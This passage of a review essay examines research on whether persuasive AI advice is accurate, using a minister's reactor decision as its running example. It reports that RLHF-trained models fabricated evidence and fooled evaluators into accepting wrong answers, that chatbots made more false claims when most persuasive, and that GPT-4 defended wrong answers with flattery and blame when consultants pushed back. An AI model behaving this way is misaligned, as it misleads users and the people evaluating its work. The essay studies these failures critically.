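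Schoemaker has a point, because the two studies measured different things. His students gave ranges for uncertain quantities, while the transport experts said how sure they were of a recommendation. An expert could come to expect a much wider range of futures and still be sure that a port needs a new rail line. The transport study is therefore weak evidence against Schoemaker's explanation, though his own study had no control group and didn't test the explanation directly.

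Using several scenarios seems more useful for choosing a plan than for estimating probabilities. Transport experts chose more flexible strategies after seeing the full set of scenarios, and people who explained two outcomes were less biased towards either. But Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to too many futures, and the business students seem to have picked whichever scenario matched the latest sales figures. A minister could reasonably use a varied set of scenarios to look for weaknesses in the reactor contract, but should estimate the chance of a shortage separately, preferably before reading any of them.

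### What nobody has tested

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues say that there are at least 23 ways of building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. They call for many more experiments, some online and some in real organisations, alongside the case studies that dominate the field. Critics argue that laboratory experiments leave out the complexity that scenario planning is meant to deal with. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that researchers can test one part of a complicated process, just as doctors test individual treatments for diseases with many causes.

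Derbyshire and colleagues' ideal experiment would choose participants at random from the people who make strategy, then randomly assign them to plan with or without scenarios. They don't think any study has met this standard. Managers in one company talk to each other, so those using scenarios would soon influence those who weren't. The researchers suggest running an experiment during a real company's scenario exercise and repeating it at several other companies.

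Even that would mainly show whether people thought differently afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues don't know how long the changes in their experts' opinions lasted, or whether they would have been the same if the experts had been accountable for the decisions. Researchers also can't easily judge scenario planning by how decisions turn out, because many other things affect the results.

A large enough trial could average out those other influences. Suppose scenario planning raised the share of good long-range decisions from 50% to 60%, which would be a big improvement. Researchers would need nearly 400 organisations planning with scenarios, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. They would then have to wait fifteen years for the results if the decisions were like the minister's.

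## Experiments on whether persuasive AI text is accurate

The experiments with scenarios measured how the scenarios changed people's judgement, but most did not measure whether the scenarios were accurate. Researchers studying political persuasion by AI have measured both persuasion and accuracy, because much of what a chatbot tells a voter is about the present and can be fact-checked. Their work gives the most direct evidence on the persuasiveness-accuracy gap, the difference between how convincing advice is and how correct it is.

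### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these studies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part. Most talked with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by how much higher the final ratings were than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

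To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim the models made, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers did the same job for 198 messages, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's. The claims averaged 77, and 81% of them scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. This threshold is lenient, but the results were similar when the researchers used average scores instead.

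The models were less accurate when they were most persuasive. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective set, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence instructions, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in one part of the study and 10 in another. The drop was smaller for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

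The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through training. In one method, they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. A minister's staff might select scenarios in a similar way, by keeping the best-looking of a hundred drafts. In another method, the chatbot learned to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table gives the effects of these two methods on open-source Llama models, along with two other comparisons.

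| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the best prediction | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Imitation made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so persuasive text isn't always less accurate. But inaccurate claims were much more common in the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 checkable claims each instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That works out to six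 or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, and about fifteen accurate claims instead of five.

### Why many claims persuade

Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the chatbot versions the researchers tested. The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce more claims runs out of true ones.

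It is reasonable to be persuaded by a lot of facts. If four in five are true, ten facts in favour of a policy are better evidence than two, provided that whoever chose them was equally willing to report facts against it. These chatbots did not meet that condition, because they were told to argue for one side. A model could give the minister twenty true facts in favour of ordering the reactors and, on request, twenty in favour of waiting. Both lists would score 100 for accuracy, but at least one would lead to the wrong decision.

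The listener also has little time to check each claim. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about one every twenty seconds in a conversation of average length.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of volume by restricting it. The study compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had since received about eight hours of coaching. These limits restricted the length and timing of replies as well as the number of facts,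 so the result can't show that the facts alone made the difference. The coaching provides some evidence that they didn't, because it led debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation but raised their persuasiveness by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

A newer model was also persuasive when instructed to use facts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave these instructions to a version of GPT-5.6, which talked with 1,500 UK adults about 60 issues on which the earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no warning. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the newer model also made more false claims when it followed the instructions.

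### Training on human approval

The chatbots in these experiments were told to persuade, whereas a minister's staff would probably only ask for a scenario. But RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, which could teach it to persuade without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models, now very old, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

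In the first task, the model answered questions about passages several thousand words long by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 automatic tests.

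Evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the model's answers and 14 points more of its programs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The study's main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated this rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

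| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, reward based on general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

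Both before and after RLHF, the reading model made up evidence for wrong answers. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. The programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, the models improved and their errors fooled people far less often.

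Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They read the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left, so the model being trained could only guess on most of them. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When they reran the original training, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and made up quotations to support it.

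Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, giving the whole passage to both that model and the model that rewarded it. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows how often evaluators would accept the new model's remaining errors. For programming, they found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that training. They agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the 2024 study provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

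That objection seems right, but the faulty set-up is closer to scenario writing than the corrected one, because people rating a scenario for 2041 can't look up the answer either. The comparison isn't exact, because a rater who takes the trouble can look up how long reactors take to build and mark down a five-year schedule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that collecting people's preferences usually skips this laborious step.

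### Paid persuaders and a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Because the questions had correct answers, the study could show whether persuasion left people better informed, which studies of political opinions can't. Each of 888 people answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts of events, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. The human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz-taker picked the answer they had argued for.

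Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Quiz-takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, and the table shows how persuasion changed accuracy.

| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the truth | Correct answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
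| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its false ones lowered it by 15.1. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of true and false arguments, an adviser as persuasive as Claude would have to argue for the right answer more than about 55% of the time (15.1 / 27.3) to leave people better off than having no adviser. For the human persuaders, whose gains and losses were equal, the figure is 50%. A more persuasive adviser has larger effects whether it is right or wrong, so it is more important to know how often it is right.

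Even so, quiz-takers rejected most of the false answers. Their agreement with Claude's false answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its true ones barely changed. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. A second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, found a similar decline. DeepSeek was better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but not significantly better at persuading them of true answers.

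Part of Claude's advantage may come from how it wrote. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words like "absolutely" and "completely". People agreed more with persuaders who used such words often. Liu and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because they counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them.

### Four wrong answers in a row

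The quiz-takers could catch some of the false arguments because they already knew a good deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder two-option questions on physics, probability and logic. Students got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Each student then had short conversations with GPT-4.5 about five of the questions. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students and never with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

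In an experiment where students never learned which answers were correct, an assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 89% of students on the fifth, and one that had been right on all four persuaded 90%. Students were unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In a similar experiment that revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded 61% and the one that had been right persuaded 95%. The groups were small, with only 35 students using the always-wrong assistant without feedback, but a larger experiment confirmed the pattern.

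In that experiment, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of about 95%. Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record talked 48% of students out of the correct answer, compared with 38% for the one with the good record, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

People could partly tell true arguments from false ones. In the first conversation, which was always about a question the student felt sure of, the assistant persuaded 84% of students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it persuaded them just as often with false arguments as with true ones. An energy official may therefore notice a mistake about reactor schedules but miss one about the neighbouring country's politics. If the official had accepted four earlier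 scenarios from the same model, all running to 2041, they would have no feedback on whether those scenarios were accurate.

### Are models more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the quiz with Claude, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, adjusted for small samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the meta-analysis found no detectable average difference.

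An average near zero is consistent with the quiz result, because individual studies can point in opposite directions. About three-quarters of the variation between the results was due to something other than chance. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that models did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but only when they also accounted for the topic and the model. They warn that this estimate may be unreliable because the analysis used five factors to explain only twelve results.

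The search for studies in the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, and several of the experiments it found used GPT-3. The experiments with debaters are newer, and they leave little doubt that recent models are more persuasive than people in written conversation. But a scenario is usually a document, and most of the results in the meta-analysis come from single messages, so the better guess may still be that AI and human authors write about equally persuasive scenarios. That should not reassure the minister, because none of the seven studies' results on persuasion depends on the text being accurate, and people have always been able to write convincing scenarios that turned out wrong.

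### From checkable claims to scenarios

In the invented scenario about the late cable and the freezing January of 2035, the only claim anyone can check today is that the neighbour also postponed the cable in 2019. Hackenburg and colleagues' method would score that claim but none of what the minister wants to know, so a scenario could get a perfect accuracy score and still be badly wrong about the 2030s.

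A scenario could also become more persuasive by including more facts about the present. If the number of claims affects officials as it affected voters, a scenario with thirty correct figures on gas prices and grid capacity would convince them more than the same scenario with three. Checking the figures might then make officials more confident in what the scenario says about 2041, even if few of the figures were relevant to it.

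In some ways the experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Most participants were students or members of the public who had a few minutes and little reason to care, whereas officials have weeks and can ask an engineer. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. An official who only reads the scenario avoids that extra persuasion, but one who questions the model about it may not, as consultants have found when trying to validate a model's answers.

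The models also had instructions to persuade people, often of a false answer, that a minister's staff would have no reason to give. It matters whether officials know what the instructions were. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. When people saw its instructions, including the one to hide its aim, their opinions moved by 6.3 points, half as much as without any warning. A department could easily attach the instructions to every AI-written scenario. Officials could then see a request to make the case for reactors, but not a slant that came from the model's training.

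In other ways, scenarios are harder to judge than the programs and answers in these experiments. The students in the programming task could run the code, yet they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs from the model trained with RLHF. The evaluators in the reading task could consult the passage. Officials can test parts of a scenario, such as a construction schedule, against past cases, but nobody can run a whole scenario to see if it fails.

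The few claims that officials can look up are still worth checking, because officials learn more from finding an error than from confirming a claim. If the 2019 postponement never happened, the scenario loses its only precedent, and officials have good reason to wonder what else the model made up. Confirming the postponement would show only that the model got one fact about the past right.

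## Studies of AI advice to managers, consultants and researchers

Most people in the persuasion experiments were answering questions outside their own field. Managers, consultants and researchers should be harder to mislead about their own work, and several studies have examined what happens when they take AI advice on open-ended problems. Many of these studies used GPT-4, a 2023 model that current ones far surpass, so its particular mistakes are outdated, but the way professionals treat confident advice has probably changed less.

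### One stock in one month

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what it would be a month later. Half of them then asked ChatGPT about the stock, working alone, while the other half discussed it in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

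*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so.

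The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference in optimism is fairly convincing. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone forecast the same price and there was only one outcome. Higher forecasts were less accurate, so Nvidia's shares presumably ended the month below what most participants expected. If the price had surged instead, the same conversations with ChatGPT would probably have made people more accurate. With 300 participants, the experiment can estimate how ChatGPT changed forecasts, but one stock in one month is almost no evidence of whether such a change usually helps.

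Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT had no live market data and may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Its detailed answers may have impressed the executives, and people in a group may tone down extreme views to avoid looking naive. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations, but other research gives the first some support. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises research by the finance professor Clifton Green and others, who found that language models rely heavily on past returns when they rank stocks, and that better prompts reduce this only modestly. A model with the same bias might extend the recent growth in data centres to 2041.

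The researchers recommend getting a first assessment from an AI and then having a team debate it. That is sensible advice, but no group in the experiment did both.

### When AI advice improved forecasts

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of 2023. Some consulted a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others consulted a biased version, which the researchers had told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

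People with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less, even though the biased assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked both assistants directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, the biased assistant's answer was 471% too high and the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high.

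A bad adviser can help people who don't know roughly how big the answer should be. Schoenegger and colleagues asked people to forecast Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and many seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price. The median forecast among users of the biased assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. With this question left out, the biased assistant still reduced error by 29%, compared with 41% for the superforecasting assistant, though its users did somewhat worse than the control group on the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

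The control group also had an AI, so we can't tell from the study whether either assistant was better than none. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the assistants are unlikely to have done harm. Energy officials already know roughly how much electricity their country uses, so they would gain less from this kind of help. They might gain more on an unfamiliar subject, such as shipping insurance for gas tankers, but they would also be less likely to notice bad advice about it.

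Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people used AI advice in a small pilot. In it, 77 students and other adults from Berkeley forecast events listed on Polymarket, an online prediction market. Some worked without AI, and the rest had one of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, or a small version of Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. The table gives their average Brier scores, multiplied by 100. Answering 50% to every question would score 25.

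| How people made their forecasts | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little added thought | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The four models on their own averaged 5.5, and the market scored 3.5. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. The worst results came from those who already had a guess and used the AI to check it, as a busy official might easily do. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their guess rather than challenge it.

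But Ming sorted people into these groups after seeing how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. The people who reasoned well with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, and these traits, rather than their approach, may explain their accuracy. If so, telling other people to copy the approach might achieve little.

AI sometimes does better without human help. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more. Everyone saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best of three investors with business-school training ordered 67% correctly, and a combined ranking from 346 managers got 56%, barely better than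 chance. Combining human and AI rankings didn't improve on the best model's accuracy.

The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be luck, but the gap between Gemini and the managers is too large for that. The models made their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. This is good evidence that AI judgement about business can be accurate as well as fluent. It is weaker evidence about reactors, because the models' training data probably covers thousands of crowdfunding campaigns and their outcomes, but far fewer national reactor programmes. Some leading models also did badly, including Anthropic's Claude models, which came near the bottom of the AI rankings despite high scores on common benchmarks. Choosing an adviser by general reputation would therefore not have identified the best one.

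Adding people has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how accurately prediction markets forecast whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Human-only markets were the most accurate in some fields, and a market that mixed people and AI was the most accurate in another.

### Consultants who trusted a wrong answer

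In 2023, the Boston Consulting Group and academics tested GPT-4 with 758 of the firm's junior consultants. Some had a creative task, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. The others used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with executives to decide which of a fictitious clothing company's three brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this second task so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed an important clue in the interviews.

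*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) gives the results for the clothing company. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received a short training session. BCG's headline figure, that consultants did 23% worse with GPT-4, seems to combine the two GPT-4 groups. Their average of about 65% is 19 percentage points below 84.5%, or 23% lower in relative terms.

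The training had included an example of GPT-4 failing at this sort of reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily. BCG suspects that half an hour of practice made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. Many participants said they found GPT-4's reasons for its recommendation very convincing. A department's warning to its officials about AI-written scenarios may therefore not be enough.

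On the creative task, human graders rated the work of consultants with GPT-4 about 32% higher than the work of those without it. They marked creativity, persuasiveness, analysis and writing. On the clothing case, where GPT-4 lowered scores, graders marked only whether the answer was correct. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the grading may not explain the opposite results. But graders can judge a scenario for 2041 only on qualities like those marked in the creative task, because they have no correct answer to check it against.

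The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how often consultants would meet such cases, and a current model might well solve this one. The more lasting finding is that some professionals who could probably have found the answer themselves accepted a wrong one. On the creative task, consultants using GPT-4 also produced ideas that were 41% less diverse than the control group's, even when people edited the text. A similar loss of diversity would be a serious drawback in a set of scenarios.

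### What happened when consultants pushed back

Officials can question a model about its advice, as 72 BCG consultants did in a study described in Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to choose between a fictitious company's clothing brands, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts, about 60 per person. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that the 72 came from a larger group of 244 and that all 72 had tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Validating meant checking facts, exposing flaws or pushing back, according to Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*.

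GPT-4 usually kept its recommendation and argued for it harder. Its first replies added supporting statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, the replies also included apologies, flattery and assurances of openness. Under further pressure, they combined claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language about working together. One reply apologised for the confusion and then blamed the user, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

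The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their expert judgement. Extra factual claims also seemed to make Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots more persuasive. An official who asks whether five years is long enough to build a reactor might get a page of accurate figures about fast construction projects and come away less worried.

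Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is out of date and that the business case may not have a correct answer, in which case defending its answer was not a mistake. But the case appears to be the one from the earlier experiment, in which 84.5% of consultants working alone reached the answer its designers considered correct. The objection about age is stronger, because newer models may respond differently to a challenge, and researchers would need new logs to find out how. Researchers also can't tell from a log what the consultants would have decided if GPT-4 had conceded the point.

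The researchers suggest that companies train employees to recognise these tactics, to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers. They also recommend "judge agents", separate models that criticise the first model's output. Checking outside the chat is good advice for facts that have a source, such as past construction times. A judge agent would not be drawn into the argument, but like any model judge it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the first model. Walsh reports no trial of these remedies.

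### The same advice for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested whether AI advice depends on the company that asks for it. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven choices that managers often face:

- explore new markets or exploit existing ones
- centralise authority or decentralise it
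- favour short-term results or long-term ones
- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- innovate radically or incrementally
- make a distinctive product or sell a standard one cheaply
- automate jobs or use technology to augment workers

Each model answered each question 50 times. On most questions, nearly all the models leaned the same way, towards distinctive products, augmenting workers and long-term results. Their answers were clearly divided only on the choice between new and existing markets. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", because the models seem to favour whatever sounds good in current business writing.

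They then ran more than 15,000 trials in which they varied the wording of the ChatGPT prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. In more than 15,000 others, they varied the context, which ranged from a one-line mention of an industry to a detailed description of a technology start-up, a bank or a construction company.

| Change | Effect on the share of favoured answers |
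|---|---|
| Rewording, for the choices about distinctive products and augmenting workers | Fell by less than 2% |
| Rewording, for the other five choices | Moved by 22% on average, up or down |
| Reversing the order of the two options | Fell by 19% |
| Adding context about the company | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

This is strong evidence that the advice is uniform, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Romasanta and colleagues had no data on how any company fared after following it, and no agreed right answer for any of the companies they described. The reasoning, as Rogelberg (2026) explains it in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, is that if models based their advice on the details of each situation, their choices should have varied. That follows only if the best choice also varied; a doctor can be right to advise every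 patient not to smoke, even while ignoring the details of each case.

Romasanta and colleagues reply that the best strategy does vary between companies, and point to Walmart and Costco, which built huge businesses on low prices. These examples show that low prices can work, but not how often they are the better choice. Suppose a distinctive product is best for 70% of companies. A model that always recommends one will be right 70% of the time. A model that recommends one to a random 70% of companies will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Varied advice is better only when the adviser can tell which companies are the exceptions.

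The effect of reversing the options is better evidence of error, because the order of two strategies doesn't affect which is better. If the 19% means percentage points, at least 19 companies in 100 would get different advice depending on the order. Assuming one option really is better, one of the two answers must be wrong in each of those cases, so the model would be wrong at least 9.5% of the time, averaged over both orders. The true error rate could be much higher, since a model can also give the same wrong answer both times.

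Advice that would be the same for anyone is of limited use, even if it is correct. The choice between ordering reactors and waiting probably resembles a choice between long-term and short-term results, and a model that nearly always chooses the long term may recommend the reactors whatever the facts are. Officials can easily test this by reversing the order of the options, then changing the facts so that waiting is clearly better, perhaps with half the expected demand and twice the reactor price. If the model still recommends ordering the reactors, its recommendation contains no information about the country's situation. Asking a second model may not help, because the models in these trials tended to choose the same kinds of options.

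Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to use models to find more options, not to choose between them, and to ask for the strongest case for the option a model tends to neglect. They also warn of a "hybrid trap", because ChatGPT often recommended pursuing both strategies at once when it was free to do so, which they think leads to a loss of focus. This warning seems too general. A minister who orders two reactors with an option to buy more is also combining two strategies, and that may be the most sensible choice when demand in 2041 is so uncertain.

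### Research ideas before and after the work

None of the trendslop trials measured the results of following the advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) didn't either. Its evaluators gave AI-written business plans about the same scores as plans by entrepreneurs who had applied to a leading start-up programme, but nobody started the companies that the AI had planned.

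Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas proposed by humans and by AI. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals for research on language models, and those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received higher scores than those from human researchers. For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each a proposal on a topic the researcher had chosen, 19 of them written by humans and 24 by AI, without saying which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

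The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Before the work was done, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the idea to work, and afterwards it meant how well the idea had worked.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
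| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. On effectiveness, they fell by nearly 1.9 points, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but doesn't establish that they were worse.

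Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed both kinds of proposal about equally faithfully, and the code was equally good. The researchers made about three changes to each project, mostly to details such as the choice of data. Six of the AI proposals called for human evaluation, often by native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. This hurt some of the projects, but when Si and colleagues left those six out, scores still fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

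The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that reviewers who had only a proposal to read often assumed the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Once they could see the experiments, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons with simpler methods and heavy computing requirements. Officials reading a scenario about new reactors may make the same assumption when they discuss what steady power would do for the economy before asking whether the builders can finish on time.

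Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing plausibility against results. Experts judged the same ideas twice, first from the text alone and then with the results, without knowing which ideas came from an AI. Someone choosing projects by the first scores would have favoured the AI's ideas and gained nothing from it. The first and second scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting than the other AI ideas once the results were in.

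The comparison with scenarios is still loose. The ideas were all methods of prompting language models, which a researcher can test in a few months, and the final scores were expert opinions, though better informed ones. The reviewers were judging whether a method was good, not whether a chain of events would happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Newer models can partly predict how research ideas will turn out. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and then ran the experiments, as reported in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). Before seeing the results, five models predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation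 in the results (R² = 0.49). Under simple statistical assumptions, someone who always ran the idea it ranked highest would get about 70% of the benefit of the best idea, since √0.49 is 0.7.

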